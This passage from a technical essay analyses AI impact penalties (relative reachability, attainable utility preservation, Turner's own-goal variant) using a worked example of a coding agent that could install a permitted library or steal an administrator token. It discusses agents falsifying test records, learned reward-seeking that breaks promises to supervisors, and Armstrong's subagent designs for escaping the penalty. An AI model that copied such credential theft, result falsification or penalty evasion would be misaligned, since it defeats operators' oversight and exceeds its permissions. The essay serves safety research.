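An example small enough to calculate by hand can supply the missing comparison between a harmless gain in options and a harmful one. Suppose a coding agent working on one machine could bring about ten outcomes. Four are available immediately, such as editing a configuration file. Two more, passing the project's tests and building its documentation, require a library. The remaining four are changes to four company servers, which require an administrator's token. The agent can install the library or copy the token from a readable file, and either takes one command. Its permitted scope covers the library but not the token.

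Each outcome earns a reward of 1 the first time the agent brings it about and nothing after that. Commands have deterministic effects, and neither the library nor the token takes away anything the agent could do before. The discount factor is 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used in their grids. The values come from the formulas, not an experiment, and are unweighted unless they include λ.

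The token opens twice as many outcomes as the library, so a penalty that counts gains can easily distinguish the two. Distinguishing two tokens with identical rights would be much harder.

### Relative reachability on the machine

The outcomes are the states whose reachability matters for RR. After a no-op, a library outcome is two commands away (install, then act), so its reachability is 0.996² = 0.992. After the install, it is one command away, so its reachability is 0.996. The token brings the four server outcomes closer in the same way. Neither command puts any outcome further away than a no-op does, so decrease-only RR is 0 for both.

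The list is incomplete, though, because RR averages over all states, including the machine's original state. This adds an eleventh outcome, "machine exactly as found". After a no-op the machine is still in that state, so the baseline reachability is 1. If the install overwrites a file and nobody can undo it, the eleventh outcome can never be reached again, and RR for the install is 1/11, or about 0.09.

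Deleting the agent's copy of the token returns the machine to its original state, so undiscounted RR for the token is still 0. Discounted RR is 0.004/11, or about 0.0004, because the deletion takes one command. The penalty for the permitted install is now 250 times the penalty for stealing the token.

A fuller list of states could raise the install's penalty further. Suppose every state of the machine comes in two versions, one with the old file and one with the new. The agent can reach both versions before the install but only the new-file versions afterwards. It loses access to half the states, so undiscounted RR is 0.5.

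Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people often value the ability to reach some states much more than others. A weight near zero on "machine exactly as found" would remove most of the install's penalty. No choice of weights would help with the token, however, because the weights multiply losses, and the token causes none beyond the one step it takes to drop it.

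If RR counted gains as well as losses, discounted RR on the original list of ten outcomes would be only 0.0008 for the install and 0.0016 for the token. Undiscounted RR would still be 0 for both, because the agent could already reach every outcome, given time.

### Opportunities that stand and opportunities that lapse

AUP gives almost the same small numbers. Take one auxiliary goal for each of the ten outcomes, and start with the goal of passing the tests. If the agent installs the library now, it can earn the reward with its second command, so the action value is 0.996. If it waits now, it can install the library at the next step and earn the reward with its third command, so the action value is 0.996². The difference is

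0.996 − 0.996² = 0.996 × 0.004 = 0.003984.

The documentation goal changes by the same amount. The other eight goals don't change, since installing the library and waiting both use up one step. The denominator is the sum of the ten no-op values: four of 0.996 and six of 0.992016, which makes 9.936. The penalties are therefore

install: 2 × 0.003984 ÷ 9.936 = 0.0008

token: 4 × 0.003984 ÷ 9.936 = 0.0016.

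The formula correctly penalizes the token grab more than the install, and the penalty is twice as large, as the numbers of outcomes would suggest. But both penalties are tiny compared with a reward of 1. As with the off-switch, the agent could have taken the token one step later anyway, so the formula measures only the advantage of having it one step sooner. Using the token afterwards to change one server adds only 0.0004, which brings the total penalty for the theft to 0.0020.

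Now suppose an administrator is about to delete the file, so that this is the agent's last chance to copy the token. After a no-op, the four server goals are worth nothing. After the copy, they are worth 0.996 each. The denominator shrinks to 5.968, because four of its ten terms have become zero, and the token's penalty is

4 × 0.996 ÷ 5.968 = 0.67.

That is more than 400 times the earlier value, for the same command and the same token. This penalty is unrelated to the weight of 0.67 in the grid experiments. If instead the package mirror is about to close and the token file stays where it is, the same calculation applies to the library. The value of each of its two goals rises from 0 to 0.996, the denominator is 7.952, and the install's penalty is 0.25.

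| Opportunity about to lapse | Install | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0008 | 0.0016 |
| Copying the token | 0.0013 | 0.67 |
| Installing the library | 0.25 | 0.0020 |

When the mirror is about to close, the penalty for the permitted install is 125 times the penalty for the token theft. The rows differ only in the time limit on the opportunity. The agent's permissions and the number of outcomes each command makes possible are the same in every row.

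Operators can limit the damage from a leaked token by making it expire within minutes. A token that never expires gives a thief longer to use it, yet AUP penalizes its theft least, because the agent could always take it later. AUP would therefore help least at companies that are careless with credentials.

With rollouts, the penalty can reflect an opportunity that disappears several steps after the command. If both opportunities remain available, simulating nine no-ops after each command leaves the penalties at 0.0008 for the install and 0.0016 for the token. If the administrator deletes the token file during those nine steps, the token's penalty rises to 0.67, provided that the designer also calculates the denominator at the end of the rollout. The one-step comparison would still give 0.0016 until just before the deletion.

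A lower discount factor makes each step of delay matter more. At 0.9, the penalties rise to 0.021 for the install and 0.043 for the token when both opportunities stand, but the token's penalty is still about twice the install's. In the grids, Turner and colleagues found that a low discount factor also led to a substantial penalty for ordinary movement, because it made auxiliary values sensitive to the agent's immediate surroundings. They got the best results in the crate grid with a discount factor of about 0.996.

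The total penalty also depends on the number of commands. If the install takes three commands instead of one, each command brings the two library goals one step closer, and the three penalties add up to 0.0024. That is more than the 0.0016 penalty for copying the token, even though the library opens half as many outcomes. Real installs often take several commands, while reading a file takes one.

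### The counting problem

The one-step count avoids these difficulties with time because it uses no discount factor and doesn't depend on whether the agent could have taken the same step later. It is the share of listed outcomes that the agent can bring about immediately with what it currently holds. The share starts at 4/10. The install raises it to 6/10, a gain of 0.2, and the token raises it to 8/10, a gain of 0.4.

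But the count depends on how the designer lists the outcomes. "Passing the tests" is one outcome, but if the project has ten tests, the designer could list each as a separate outcome. The list would then have 19 entries: four available at once, eleven that need the library and four that need the token. The install would add 11/19, about 0.58, and the token 4/19, about 0.21, which reverses their order even though nothing on the machine has changed.

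Empowerment has the same weakness. If waiting and the two preparatory commands don't count, the agent can initially choose between four outcomes over a single step, which is 2 bits of empowerment. On the short list, the install raises this to log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits and the token raises it to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. On the long list, the install raises it to log₂ 15 = 3.91 bits and the token still raises it to 3, so the ranking reverses. AUP's ranking also reverses if each entry has its own auxiliary goal.

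| Measure | Install, 10 outcomes | Token, 10 outcomes | Install, 19 outcomes | Token, 19 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in one-step count | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Gain in empowerment (bits) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| AUP penalty, both opportunities standing | 0.0008 | 0.0016 | 0.0023 | 0.0008 |

A measure in bits also depends on the order of the agent's actions, because one bit is a doubling of the outcomes the agent already has. Taking the token always adds four outcomes. This adds 1 bit if the agent takes the token first (four outcomes to eight), 0.74 bits after the install (six to ten), and only 0.34 bits after the install on the long list (15 to 19). An agent with a large toolbox would therefore receive a much smaller penalty than a poorly equipped agent for the same theft.

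Counting outcomes also ignores which ones the agent has. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. Its empowerment could stay the same, so a penalty on lost empowerment would miss the destruction of the sushi. If copying the token on the ten-outcome machine permanently broke the four outcomes the agent started with but gave it four others, the one-step count and empowerment would not change. Undiscounted RR would be 0.4 and AUP would be 0.40, because those formulas compare the outcomes one by one.

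Weights can fix the count. If each of the ten test results gets a tenth of the weight of a server change, the gains return to 0.2 and 0.4. But a designer has to decide to count the ten test results as one thing and the four servers as four. Another designer might list every file on every server separately, and then the token's gain would be far larger than the library's.

Even with random auxiliary goals, someone has to decide which outcomes to list separately. Turner and colleagues gave every state in their grids a random value between 0 and 1 under each goal. Suppose that each goal assigns such values to the outcomes on the machine, and that the agent cares only about achieving the highest-valued one. On the short list, that outcome requires the library for 2/10 of the goals on average and the token for 4/10. On the long list, the shares are 11/19 and 4/19, the same as the gains in the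 one-step count. The choice is easy to miss in a gridworld because the program that runs the grid fixes the list of states, but on a real machine someone has to say which differences between files and servers make two states different.

Turner and colleagues speculate that a small set of goals related to the task might be enough in more complex settings. They imagine an agent that learns to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets with factory equipment. When it later receives a more ambitious job, the earlier skills serve as auxiliary goals, and the agent incurs a penalty for anything that affects them. A coding agent's penalties would therefore depend on its training history. If none of its earlier tasks involved the company's servers, taking the token affects no auxiliary goal and the penalty is 0.

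A later paper, *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, offers a more principled way to set the weights. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) consider an agent that won't learn its true objective until a later step. They show that the best behaviour balances reward from the provisional objective against the ability to achieve a range of future tasks. If the weights are the probabilities that people will ask for each task, the ten test results have to share the probability that anyone will want the tests passed, so splitting the entry doesn't change the penalty.

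This would solve the counting problem but lose the penalty on gains. Being able to carry out future tasks counts as a benefit in that setting, so a token that might be useful later raises the agent's score. The approach suits a designer who wants an agent to keep its options open, but it doesn't discourage the agent from collecting new ones.

### A penalty on the agent's own goal

In 2020, Turner proposed the own-goal penalty, a variant that needs no list of outcomes. It applies only when the agent becomes better able to achieve its task goal. He argued that agents gain power in order to achieve their own goals. If the penalty uses separate auxiliary goals, a very capable agent might find a plan that makes it far better at its task without changing the auxiliary values. A penalty based on the task goal measures the same ability that the agent wants.

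The derivation starts from AUP with the task goal as its only auxiliary goal:

λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)| ÷ Q(s, no-op).

An action value includes the reward the action earns immediately, so the agent would incur a penalty simply for earning reward. Turner therefore replaced each action value in the upper part with the value of the state that follows. He also dropped the penalty on decreases, so the agent could choose a cautious plan that earns less, or use up a one-off source of reward, without a penalty.

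The remaining change concerns the denominator. An agent that is already powerful has a high no-op value, so dividing by that value would make further gains cheaper for it. The differences in the upper part can also be very small, as they are for the standing token. Turner divided instead by what the agent loses if it waits for one step. The result, his equation 5, is

own-goal penalty = λ × max( V(state after a) − V(state after no-op), 0 ) ÷ ( V(s) − Q(s, no-op) ).

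When effects are uncertain, the two values in the numerator are averages over the possible next states. If waiting is already the best action, the denominator is zero and Turner has the agent wait.

Suppose the agent's task on the machine is to pass the tests, for a reward of 1. Before it does anything, the value of its state is 0.996, because the reward comes with the second command. The no-op value is 0.992016, so waiting costs 0.003984. After the install, the agent can earn the reward with its next command and the value is 1. After a no-op, the value is 0.996. The penalty for the install is therefore

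λ × (1 − 0.996) ÷ 0.003984 = λ ÷ 0.996 = 1.004λ,

slightly more than the full weight.

Copying the token doesn't help the agent pass the tests, so the resulting state has the same value as after a no-op, 0.996, and the penalty is 0. For a task that needs a library, the own-goal penalty applies only to the permitted setup action and not to the unpermitted gain of four servers.

Copying the token incurs a penalty only if the token helps with the task. Suppose one of the servers stores the test results, and the agent earns its reward as soon as that record shows that the tests passed. Once it has the token, the agent could change the record with its next command. The value after copying the token is then 1, and the penalty is 1.004λ, the same as for installing the library. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two actions because the honest and dishonest routes to the reward are equally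 short.

Turner's case for the variant concerned much more capable systems than a coding agent with one token. He argued that the reward after the penalty can never exceed the task reward, so limiting the agent's ability to earn task reward also limits its ability to earn the penalized reward it is trained to maximize. He noted that its ability to earn penalized reward could still rise until it equaled its ability to earn task reward. This argument concerns how much power the agent can gain in total and doesn't imply that the penalty will fall on the right steps.

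### The dispute over the own-goal penalty

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that an optimal agent's expectations don't change when it carries out its plan. If the world is deterministic and the agent predicts it perfectly, the agent knows from the start how much reward it will collect. On the machine, the reward for passing the tests is worth 0.996 before the install and 1 after it. The value rises only because the reward is one step closer and so is discounted less, which the agent already expected.

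To get a number above zero, the formula therefore has to compare the agent's expectations with less informed ones, in this case its expectations after a wasted step. The numerator and denominator both measure how much the agent loses from a one-step delay, so their ratio is close to 1 for any step of the best plan, which is why the penalty here is 1.004λ. A step towards a small test run and a step towards control of a data centre would incur the same penalty, provided each was the best next move.

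Shah worked this out for a plan of any length and found a penalty of λ/γ at each further step, as long as some action is always better than waiting. He added these up over an endless plan, got an infinite total, and concluded that the agent could never follow its best plan indefinitely. But his sum doesn't discount later penalties. With discounting, the total is λ ÷ (0.996 × 0.004), or about 251λ. An agent that can earn at most 1 per step can collect at most 250, so a weight λ near 1 still cancels everything the best plan could earn. The correction doesn't affect his main complaint, that the total should depend on whether the plan gains power.

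Shah then tried a fixed denominator, in a deterministic world where a no-op changes nothing. If the agent's actions are never worse than the no-op, the penalty amounts to subtracting a fixed fraction of each later state's value from that state's reward. The agent therefore loses reward in proportion to how good the states it reaches are for its task. Shah thought this was closer to satisficing, which means settling for a good enough result, or to quantilization, in which an agent picks from the top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best. He preferred those methods because they are simpler.

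Separate auxiliary goals are less vulnerable to this objection. The agent isn't following the best plan for them, so its ability to achieve them can rise or fall as it works on something else. Shah considered these changes a good proxy for power, though one an agent could game, and thought Turner's variant lost most of this benefit.

Turner replied that power in the ordinary sense involves opportunities that someone of roughly human intelligence could notice and exploit. An agent that acquires a lot of money has gained power in this sense even if it foresaw every step. Shah answered that many intuitive instructions, such as "be nice", would also solve the problem if someone could make them precise. He conceded that there was more hope of defining power without reference to people. The ordinary sense fits the token better than equation 5 does, since anyone can see that administrator access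 to four servers is an opportunity. However, it doesn't provide a formula.

Turner and Shah also disagreed about whether the idea is clear in plain words. Turner compared the agent to a factory manager whose boss demands a lot of paperclips this month but forbids increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager could still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours, or switch to a source of steel that causes fewer defects. Turner called these good questions and put off answering them. A coding agent's install is similarly hard to classify because it could count as a repair or an upgrade. People settle such cases when they state the permitted scope, whereas a measure of ability has to settle them by calculation.

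Another critic argued that the variant penalizes long-term planning. Suppose a single action earns 1 at every step and leaves the world unchanged, while a series of ten actions earns nothing until the last, which earns more than 10. Under the own-goal penalty, the agent might keep repeating the single action, even if the series needs hardly any resources.

If a task on the machine is worth 1 and needs several setup commands, each command incurs a penalty of λ/0.996. At a weight of λ = 0.125, the agent would complete a seven-command setup but abandon an eight-command one, because eight commands bring the discounted penalties to 0.99 and the discounted reward is only 0.97. When Turner tested equation 5 on the off-switch grid, the agent disabled the switch at weights up to 0.125 and left it alone at higher weights. These weights may not carry over to the machine, which is a different environment.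 If they did, any weight that protected the off-switch would also rule out an ordinary eight-command setup.

Turner replied that penalties don't always reduce performance. He reported that in SafeLife, a larger simulation where agents can damage patterns that grow and move, AUP agents often did about 50% better at the original task than agents without a penalty. The AUP agents had a separate auxiliary goal, so the result doesn't answer the complaint about the own-goal version. When Turner and his co-authors used the task reward as the auxiliary goal in SafeLife, the agent earned about as much reward and caused about as many side effects as an agent with no penalty. Changes in the agent's ability to achieve the task did not correlate with side effects.

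Another criticism was that the denominator reduces the penalty for gains when waiting would lose a lot. Suppose the agent could also earn 1 for restarting a failed job, but only at this step. Waiting would then lose 1 instead of 0.004, and the penalty for installing the library at this step would fall from 1.004λ to 0.004λ. The critic feared that an agent might concentrate its gains in such moments. Turner thought that limiting the reward per step might prevent this, but a reward of 1 is enough to produce the drop. An opportunity about to lapse can therefore distort the own-goal penalty as well as AUP, here by lowering the penalty on an unrelated action.

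Krakovna objected to basing the penalty on the task goal. That goal usually isn't what people really want, or there would be no need for a penalty, so an agent's ability to achieve it is a poor measure of whether people can still get what they want. She gave the example of an AI system that designs new viruses in a laboratory. Reading biology textbooks incurs a penalty because it makes the system better at its task. Letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic incurs no penalty, because it doesn't improve the system's ability to do the task. The textbooks correspond to the library installed on the machine, and the pandemic to the irrelevant token.

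Turner answered that the variant was meant to prevent only power-seeking, not every side effect. He expected very capable systems to cause catastrophes mainly by seeking power. Krakovna wasn't convinced, because pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could all happen without anyone taking over the world.

Turner conceded that Shah and others had given good arguments that his equations didn't work as well as he would like, and said he did not consider equation 5 safe for very advanced AI. He still thought someone might find a better way to express the idea of doing a task without becoming more able to do it.

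Krakovna proposed a test that would help settle the matter. An agent whose task is to put a strawberry on a plate could do so without taking over the world, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. To pass, Turner's variant would have to make the agent deliver the strawberry without taking over the world at some penalty weight, instead of switching straight from takeover to doing nothing as the weight rises. The variant would fail a similar test on the ten-outcome machine, where the task is to pass the tests and the token doesn't help. The agent would install the library at low weights and do nothing at high ones, and the penalty wouldn't give it a reason to leave the token alone at any weight.

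## Setting the weight so that needed setup survives

The agent receives the task reward minus the penalty, and only the install helps it earn the task reward, by making the tests pass. The best argument for option-based penalties is that the task reward helps separate setup from power acquisition, so the measure doesn't have to be enough by itself.

### What the task reward contributes

In the vase and omelette cases from Krakovna and colleagues, the task reward helps distinguish two breakages that the measure scores identically. Suppose each breakage has a penalty of 0.1 before weighting, the detour round the vase reduces the task reward by 0.02, and making the omelette adds 1. The agent then does better by sparing the vase at any weight above 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2, and by making the omelette at any weight below 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. A weight of 1 therefore gives the right result in both cases.

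The choice between a plan and the next-best one depends on how much extra reward the plan brings for its extra penalty. In Turner's example, mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour and a newspaper round pays $45 for four. The round pays $11.25 an hour, but someone who values an hour at $10 should still mow the lawn, because the round's three extra hours bring in only $25 and are worth $30 to them.

Krakovna and colleagues tested a similar choice in a grid where the agent must push a box out of its way to reach a goal worth 50 points. Each step subtracts 1 point, and the path is slightly shorter if the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. With RR and attainable utility penalties, agents took the longer path under all three baselines and kept the box movable. A simpler measure gave both pushes the maximum penalty, and agents pushed the box into the corner. The reward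 for reaching the goal can justify pushing the box, but the agent takes the longer path only if the push on that path has a lower penalty.

The same reasoning applies to the ten-outcome machine. The unweighted penalties here are the gains in the one-step count, 0.2 for installing the library and 0.4 for taking the token. Passing the tests earns 1 and requires the library. If the token doesn't help, the agent gets 1 − 0.2λ by installing only the library, 1 − 0.6λ by also taking the token, and 0 by doing neither. Installing only the library is therefore the best plan for every weight λ between 0 and 5.

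A suitable weight can preserve needed setup even when the measure penalizes it more than a power grab. On the list of 19 outcomes, the penalty is 11/19 for installing the library and 4/19 for taking the token, but installing only the library is still the best plan at any weight below 1.73. An idle token grab earns no reward, so any penalty makes it a bad choice.

### Four training runs

Training for language-model agents often compares the rewards from a group of attempts at the same task. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, makes the steps of an attempt more likely if its reward was above the group's average, and less likely if it was below.

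Suppose the agent attempts each of two tasks four times at a weight of 1. In the first task, the token is unnecessary. Two runs install the library and pass the tests, a third does the same but also takes the token, and the fourth does neither. In the second task, the token is the only route to the reward. Two runs install the library and fail, one takes the token and succeeds, and one does neither.

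| Run | Reward, token unnecessary | Difference from average | Reward, token the only route | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the library | 0.8 | +0.30 | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| Installs the library | 0.8 | +0.30 | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| Takes the token | 0.4 | −0.10 | 0.6 | +0.55 |
| Does neither | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.05 |

When the token is unnecessary, the penalty works as intended and puts the run that took the token below average. Without the penalty, the three successful runs would all earn 1, and training would reinforce taking the token as strongly as it reinforces the clean installs.

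When stealing the token is the only way to complete the task, training reinforces the theft and discourages the installs. The token's penalty is twice the install's, but the reward of 1 outweighs it. The unsolvable targets in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack suggest that such tasks are not rare.

The result also depends on the other runs. Suppose the token is unnecessary and, of four runs, one installs only the library, one also takes the token, and two do neither. The rewards are 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.3, so training slightly reinforces taking the token. This could happen early in training, when most runs fail. The run that installs only the library still gets five times as much reinforcement, so taking the token should become rarer as the agent improves.

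*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) shows how hard it can be to outweigh a task reward for breaking a rule. The researchers used GRPO to teach a language model several rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then trained it in coding environments where cheating could earn reward. The model learned to cheat, and mixing in rewards for following the rules didn't reduce the cheating. Those rewards came from separate questions, however, so cheating didn't lower a run's reward. An option-based penalty is more direct because it lowers the reward of the run that takes the token, but it has to be large enough.

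### The range of usable weights

If the token is the only route to a reward of 1, the weighted penalty has to exceed the whole reward. With a penalty of 0.4, this requires a weight above 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. The install must remain worthwhile when the task needs it, which requires a weight below 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The usable weights therefore lie between 2.5 and 5. In general,

gain from power acquisition ÷ its penalty < λ < gain from setup ÷ its penalty,

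where each gain is the extra task reward compared with the next-best plan, and the penalties are unweighted.

On the list of 19 outcomes, deterring the theft requires a weight above 19/4 = 4.75, but allowing the install requires one below 19/11 ≈ 1.73, so no weight does both. The wrong ranking causes this conflict when the token is the only way to succeed, though it was harmless when the token was useless.

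Longer setups also narrow the range. If a task needs two libraries and each has a penalty of 0.2, the setup's total is 0.4, the same as the token's. No weight would then work, because it would have to be both above and below 2.5.

Even a weight inside the range may not discourage the theft immediately. At a weight of 3, in the task that requires the token, the two runs with useless installs earn −0.6 each, the run that took the token earns −0.2, and the run that did nothing earns 0. The average is −0.35, so the token run is still above it. As the useless installs disappear from later groups, the average rises and the token run falls below it. The weight would have to exceed 3.75 to discourage the theft in the original group.

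A designer can widen the range by changing the task reward instead of the measure. Suppose the agent earns 0.7 for stopping and reporting that it can't finish within its permitted scope. Taking the token then gains only 0.3 over the next-best plan, and a weight above 0.75 is enough to deter it. Even the 19-outcome list now has usable weights, from 1.43 to 1.73. But the grader has to check that the task was blocked, or the agent could collect 0.7 by giving up on tasks it could have completed.

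The range also depends on the scale of the rewards. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying the task reward and the weight by the same number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A weight of 3 for rewards of 1 is thus equivalent to a weight of 30 for rewards of 10. An agent that trains on tasks with rewards of very different sizes may need a different weight for each task.

Krakovna has suggested choosing the weight to suit the task. Discussing when a robot beside a pool should kick a bucket, she said the designer would use a low weight if the robot had to put out a fire at the other end of the pool. This makes sense for an emergency in which the robot may have to do some damage. But for a coding agent, lowering the weight for important tasks would make unauthorized access more attractive where the agent has the most to gain from it.

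### Turner's buffer theorem

These calculations assume that the designer knows every plan and its penalty. Turner proved a theorem for designers who know much less. They start with a very high weight, at which the agent does almost nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. The theorem gives conditions under which the agent does something useful well before a catastrophic plan becomes the best one.

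It requires task rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose every catastrophic plan has a total unweighted penalty of at least 1, and every reasonable plan has one of at most 0.1, so the ratio of the two bounds is ten. Suppose also that the best reasonable plan earns 0.3 more than the worst plan the designer would accept.

A catastrophic plan can earn at most 1, so at any weight above 1 its penalty exceeds its reward and the agent does better by doing nothing. The best reasonable plan loses at most 0.1λ. Once the weight is below 3, this loss is less than 0.3, so the plan beats every plan that earns too little to be acceptable. A designer who gradually lowers the weight will therefore see acceptable behaviour by the time it reaches 3, before a catastrophe becomes possible at 1.

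The weight can fall by a factor of three between those two points, which Turner calls a buffer of 2. The general condition is

ratio of penalties × difference in reward ≥ 1 + buffer,

and here 10 × 0.3 = 3.

The penalty for stealing the token is only twice the penalty for the install. With the same difference of 0.3, the left side is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is below 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Stealing one company's token isn't a catastrophe in Turner's sense, but the calculation works for any plan a designer wants to rule out.

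Suppose the agent earns 0.4 without any setup, which isn't quite acceptable. Installing the library raises this to 0.7, and using the token to falsify the test results raises it to 1. After a penalty with weight λ, the three plans are worth 0.4, 0.7 − 0.2λ and 1 − 0.4λ. All three are worth 0.4 at λ = 1.5. Falsifying the results is best below that weight and doing no setup is best above it, so no weight makes installing the library the single best plan.

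If the token's penalty were ten times the install's, falsifying the results would be worth 1 − 2λ, and the install would be best at every weight between about 0.17 and 1.5. This range is wider than the theorem guarantees, because the guarantee must hold in the worst case.

A ratio of 2 can be enough when success is all or nothing. In the earlier example, the install raised the reward from 0 to 1, and the usable weights ran from 2.5 to 5. But many coding tasks give partial credit, so a setup step may raise the reward by much less.

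Turner warns that a buffer is relative and doesn't give the designer a starting point. A team that starts at a weight of 1 because it seems like a natural choice might already be below the safe range. He suggests measuring impact in units of something trivial, such as making one paperclip, and allowing a little more at a time. He also accepts that any estimate of the ratio will be informal. On the ten-outcome machine, the action with the larger AUP penalty changed when a package mirror shut down, so a designer can't estimate the ratio once and rely on it.

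One critic preferred a hard limit on impact because a plan with enormous impact could bring an even larger reward, which would outweigh any penalty. Turner replied that rewards can't exceed 1. Even so, a hard limit of 0.3 would allow the install and rule out the token, however much reward the token could bring. It would also rule out a task that needed two libraries, and on the 19-outcome list, no limit could allow the install and rule out the token.

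### Why AUP's weight can't simply be raised

When AUP gives the token a very small penalty, a designer might raise the weight λ to compensate. In Turner and colleagues' grids, a weight above 1 stopped the agent from ever reaching its goal. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The loss therefore equaled the agent's total ability after a no-op, which is also the denominator of the AUP formula. The ratio was 1, so finishing the task always incurred a penalty of exactly λ, and the agent's final reward was 1 − λ.

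At the usual penalty weight of 0.67, the agent kept a reward of 0.33 for finishing. One-step AUP left the off-switch alone only at weights above 1, so no single weight could make it both leave the off-switch alone and finish the task in the crate grid. At very low weights, the agent in the crate grid began to cause side effects again.

On the ten-outcome machine, copying and using a standing token had a total AUP penalty of about 0.002, so deterring a theft worth 1 would require a weight of about 500. At that weight, the last step would incur a penalty of about 500 if finishing the task ended the episode, as in the grids.

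A designer could exempt the last step, but the same weight would still apply to everything else. If the package mirror were about to close, the install's penalty of 0.25 would become 125 after weighting, so the agent would give up a task worth 1 rather than install a library it was allowed to install.

### Reward as a training signal

These calculations show which plan earns the most after the penalty, and the planning agents in the grids computed that plan and followed it. Turner argued in 2022 that agents trained by policy-gradient methods, which now include GRPO, work differently. In his account, reward strengthens or weakens the computations that led to an agent's actions but doesn't give the agent a goal. Those computations continue to determine what the trained agent does, whether or not anyone is still calculating a reward.

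In one of his examples, a person rewards an agent for putting trash in a bin. The agent is probably attending to the trash when the reward arrives, so training strengthens its tendency to notice and pick up trash, without necessarily making it want reward.

An option-based penalty can discourage only what the agent does during training. If no run ever takes a token, the token's penalty has no effect, however high the weight is.

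GRPO compares each run's reward with the group average, so a penalty that every run incurs cancels out. If all four runs install the library and pass, each earns 0.8 and none differs from the average. The penalty therefore can't discourage needed setup once all runs succeed. But if all four runs also take the token, each earns 0.4 and the penalty cancels out again. It can discourage taking the token only if at least one run doesn't take it.

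The buffer theorem also does not carry over directly to trained agents, because it identifies the best plan at a given weight and a trained agent may not follow that plan. A designer who lowers the weight gradually therefore has to test the agent's behaviour at each stage. The agent may also have learned something narrower than the designer intended. For example, it may have learned to avoid a particular file in the training environment but still take a token it finds elsewhere.

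Turner now thinks it's more likely than he did in 2022 that models will learn to pursue reward. Language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen any reasoning about it. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that tampers with its reward signal rather than completing tasks.

Some models do act on their beliefs about what earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, which described a grader that rewards finishing the task for one copy and a grader that rewards honesty for the other. They then gave the models a coding task that could be finished only by breaking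 a promise to a supervisor.

A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents favoured finishing the task and 9% when they favoured honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. These results show that a model's restraint can depend on what it believes the grader rewards, and that this dependence can grow during training. They don't refute Turner's prediction, because breaking a promise to please a grader isn't tampering with the reward signal.

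An agent like this might leave the token alone during training because it expects a penalty, then take it once deployed, when it believes nobody is computing one. Raising the weight might not help, since it might only make the agent more certain of the penalty during training. A designer could check for this by adapting Højmark and colleagues' method. They would train two copies of the agent on documents that make opposite claims about whether the grader penalizes unneeded access, then compare how often each copy takes the token.

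## Checking that a low penalty means little power was gained

A suitable weight helps only if the penalty rises when the agent gains access. RR and AUP both measure what the agent could attain by following its own best plan, so the penalty can stay low while a program the agent started gains the access instead. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, worked out how this could happen in a series of posts in 2020. He reasoned about small drawn grids rather than observing trained agents.

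### The robot and the two buttons

In Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), a robot gets its reward the first time any robot steps on a blue button. A red button is used only to measure the robot's options. An auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on the red button, so if the robot is d moves away from it, the attainable utility V is γᵈ, where γ is the discount factor. The robot starts eight moves away, so if γ is 0.9, for example, V is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

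A short corridor to the blue button passes right beside the red button, where V would be 0.9. A longer corridor stays at least eight moves from the red button. Suppose the penalty counts gains in V over the inaction baseline. Nothing in the grid moves unless the robot acts, so the baseline stays at 0.43. Before weighting, the robot would incur a penalty of up to 0.9 − 0.43 = 0.47 in the short corridor and none in the long one, so a high enough weight makes it take the long corridor.

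But the robot can also build a helper from parts beside it. The helper walks down the short corridor and presses the blue button. On the way it passes within one move of the red button, but the robot itself remains eight moves away, so V is still 0.43 and the penalty is 0.

The calculation of V assumes that the robot can switch to pursuing the red button but that the helper cannot, because the helper's program counts as part of the environment. Armstrong compares the helper to a boulder rolling past the button, since it would make no sense to ask what the robot could attain if the boulder decided to turn south. But the robot avoids the penalty only if it gives up control of the helper. If it could shout "go south" and the helper would obey, V would rise to 0.9 and the penalty would return.

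The robot can also build the helper without a penalty. It assembles the body without legs, programs it to wait two turns and then act freely, and attaches the legs last. During this time, the robot's best plan for reaching the red button is to walk straight there, and the two-turn wait keeps the helper out of its way, so V never changes. From then on, the robot takes only no-ops. This leaves no difference to measure under the stepwise baseline, so the penalty is 0 whatever the helper does.

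Under the inaction baseline, the helper still has to avoid pressing the red button, although it is allowed to become able to press it. If the helper had to walk over the button, the robot could collect the red reward by waiting, so V would rise towards 1 as the helper approached.

Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* shows why that matters. In its grid example, a robot can reach the red button only by teleporting, and it gains that ability permanently by stepping on one of the glowing squares along a corridor. The penalty makes the robot zigzag to keep its distance from the squares, but its helper walks onto the nearest one and teleports to the blue button.

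A strong penalty can even give the robot a reason to build a helper. The blue button in the first grid is behind a one-way door. Without the door, the end of the long corridor is also just a few moves from the red button, so the robot is penalized on either route. It can avoid the penalty completely by staying where it is and sending a helper.

### Why gains escape and losses don't

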